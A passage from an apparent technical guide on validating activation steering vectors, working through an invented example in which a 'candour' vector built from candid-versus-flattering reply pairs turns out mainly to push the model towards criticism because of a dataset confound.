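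Someone who only wants to change the output can ignore a component $v_0$ that has no effect on the output for any relevant prompt. This component becomes a problem if they reuse the vector on different prompts or at a strength where the linear approximation fails. It also matters if they use the vector to detect the behaviour, because $v_0$ contributes to the dot product with an activation even when it doesn't affect the output.

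### A worked verdict

Suppose a team has used 200 pairs of replies to build a vector for candid feedback. Each pair responds to someone who shared a piece of writing, and one reply is candid while the other is flattering. All numbers in this example are invented, and candour scores run from 1 to 5.

| Test | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using length and layout | 51% correct | no large imbalance in either |
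| Cosine with reference vectors | length 0.03, lists 0.05, negative sentiment 0.46 | possible sentiment component |
| Output at five strengths | candour rises from 2.1 to 3.4, length and layout stay flat, negative sentences rise from 30% to 55% | sentiment shift, perhaps a natural part of candour |
| 100 random and 100 shuffled vectors | largest gain in candour 0.4, against 1.3 for the real vector | a generic push or an arbitrary split can't explain the gain |
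| Second dataset, of code reviews | its vector raises candour by 1.2 | not a quirk of the first dataset |
| Split by quality of the writing | fair verdicts rise from 54% to 78% on weak writing and fall from 81% to 52% on strong writing | a push towards criticism, deserved or not |
| Rival vector for pessimism, from the same pieces of writing | raises candour by 1.1, which is 0.2 less than the candour vector (upper bound 0.4, useful margin 0.5) | most of the gain isn't specific to candour |

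The vector passes the tests that papers report most often. It outperforms both kinds of control, works across datasets and doesn't change the length or layout of the output. A team that ran only these tests would probably release it as a candour vector.

The split by quality shows why that would be a mistake. If half of the test pieces are strong, the overall rate of fair verdicts falls only from 67.5% to 65%, even though the steered model has become much fairer to weak writing and much less fair to strong writing. The rival vector points to the same problem, since pessimism alone produces most of the gain in "candour".

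The likely cause is that everyone in the dataset had shared weak work, so the candid reply was always the critical one. The code reviews didn't reveal this because all the code was flawed. Shuffling couldn't reveal it either, because criticism and candour had the same labels.

The team should add pairs about strong writing, in which the candid reply is praise and the other reply invents faults, so that criticism appears equally often on both sides. If a vector from the new data improves verdicts on both weak and strong writing, the original problem was in the data. If it has no effect, the first vector probably worked by making the model more critical, and a prompt may work better.
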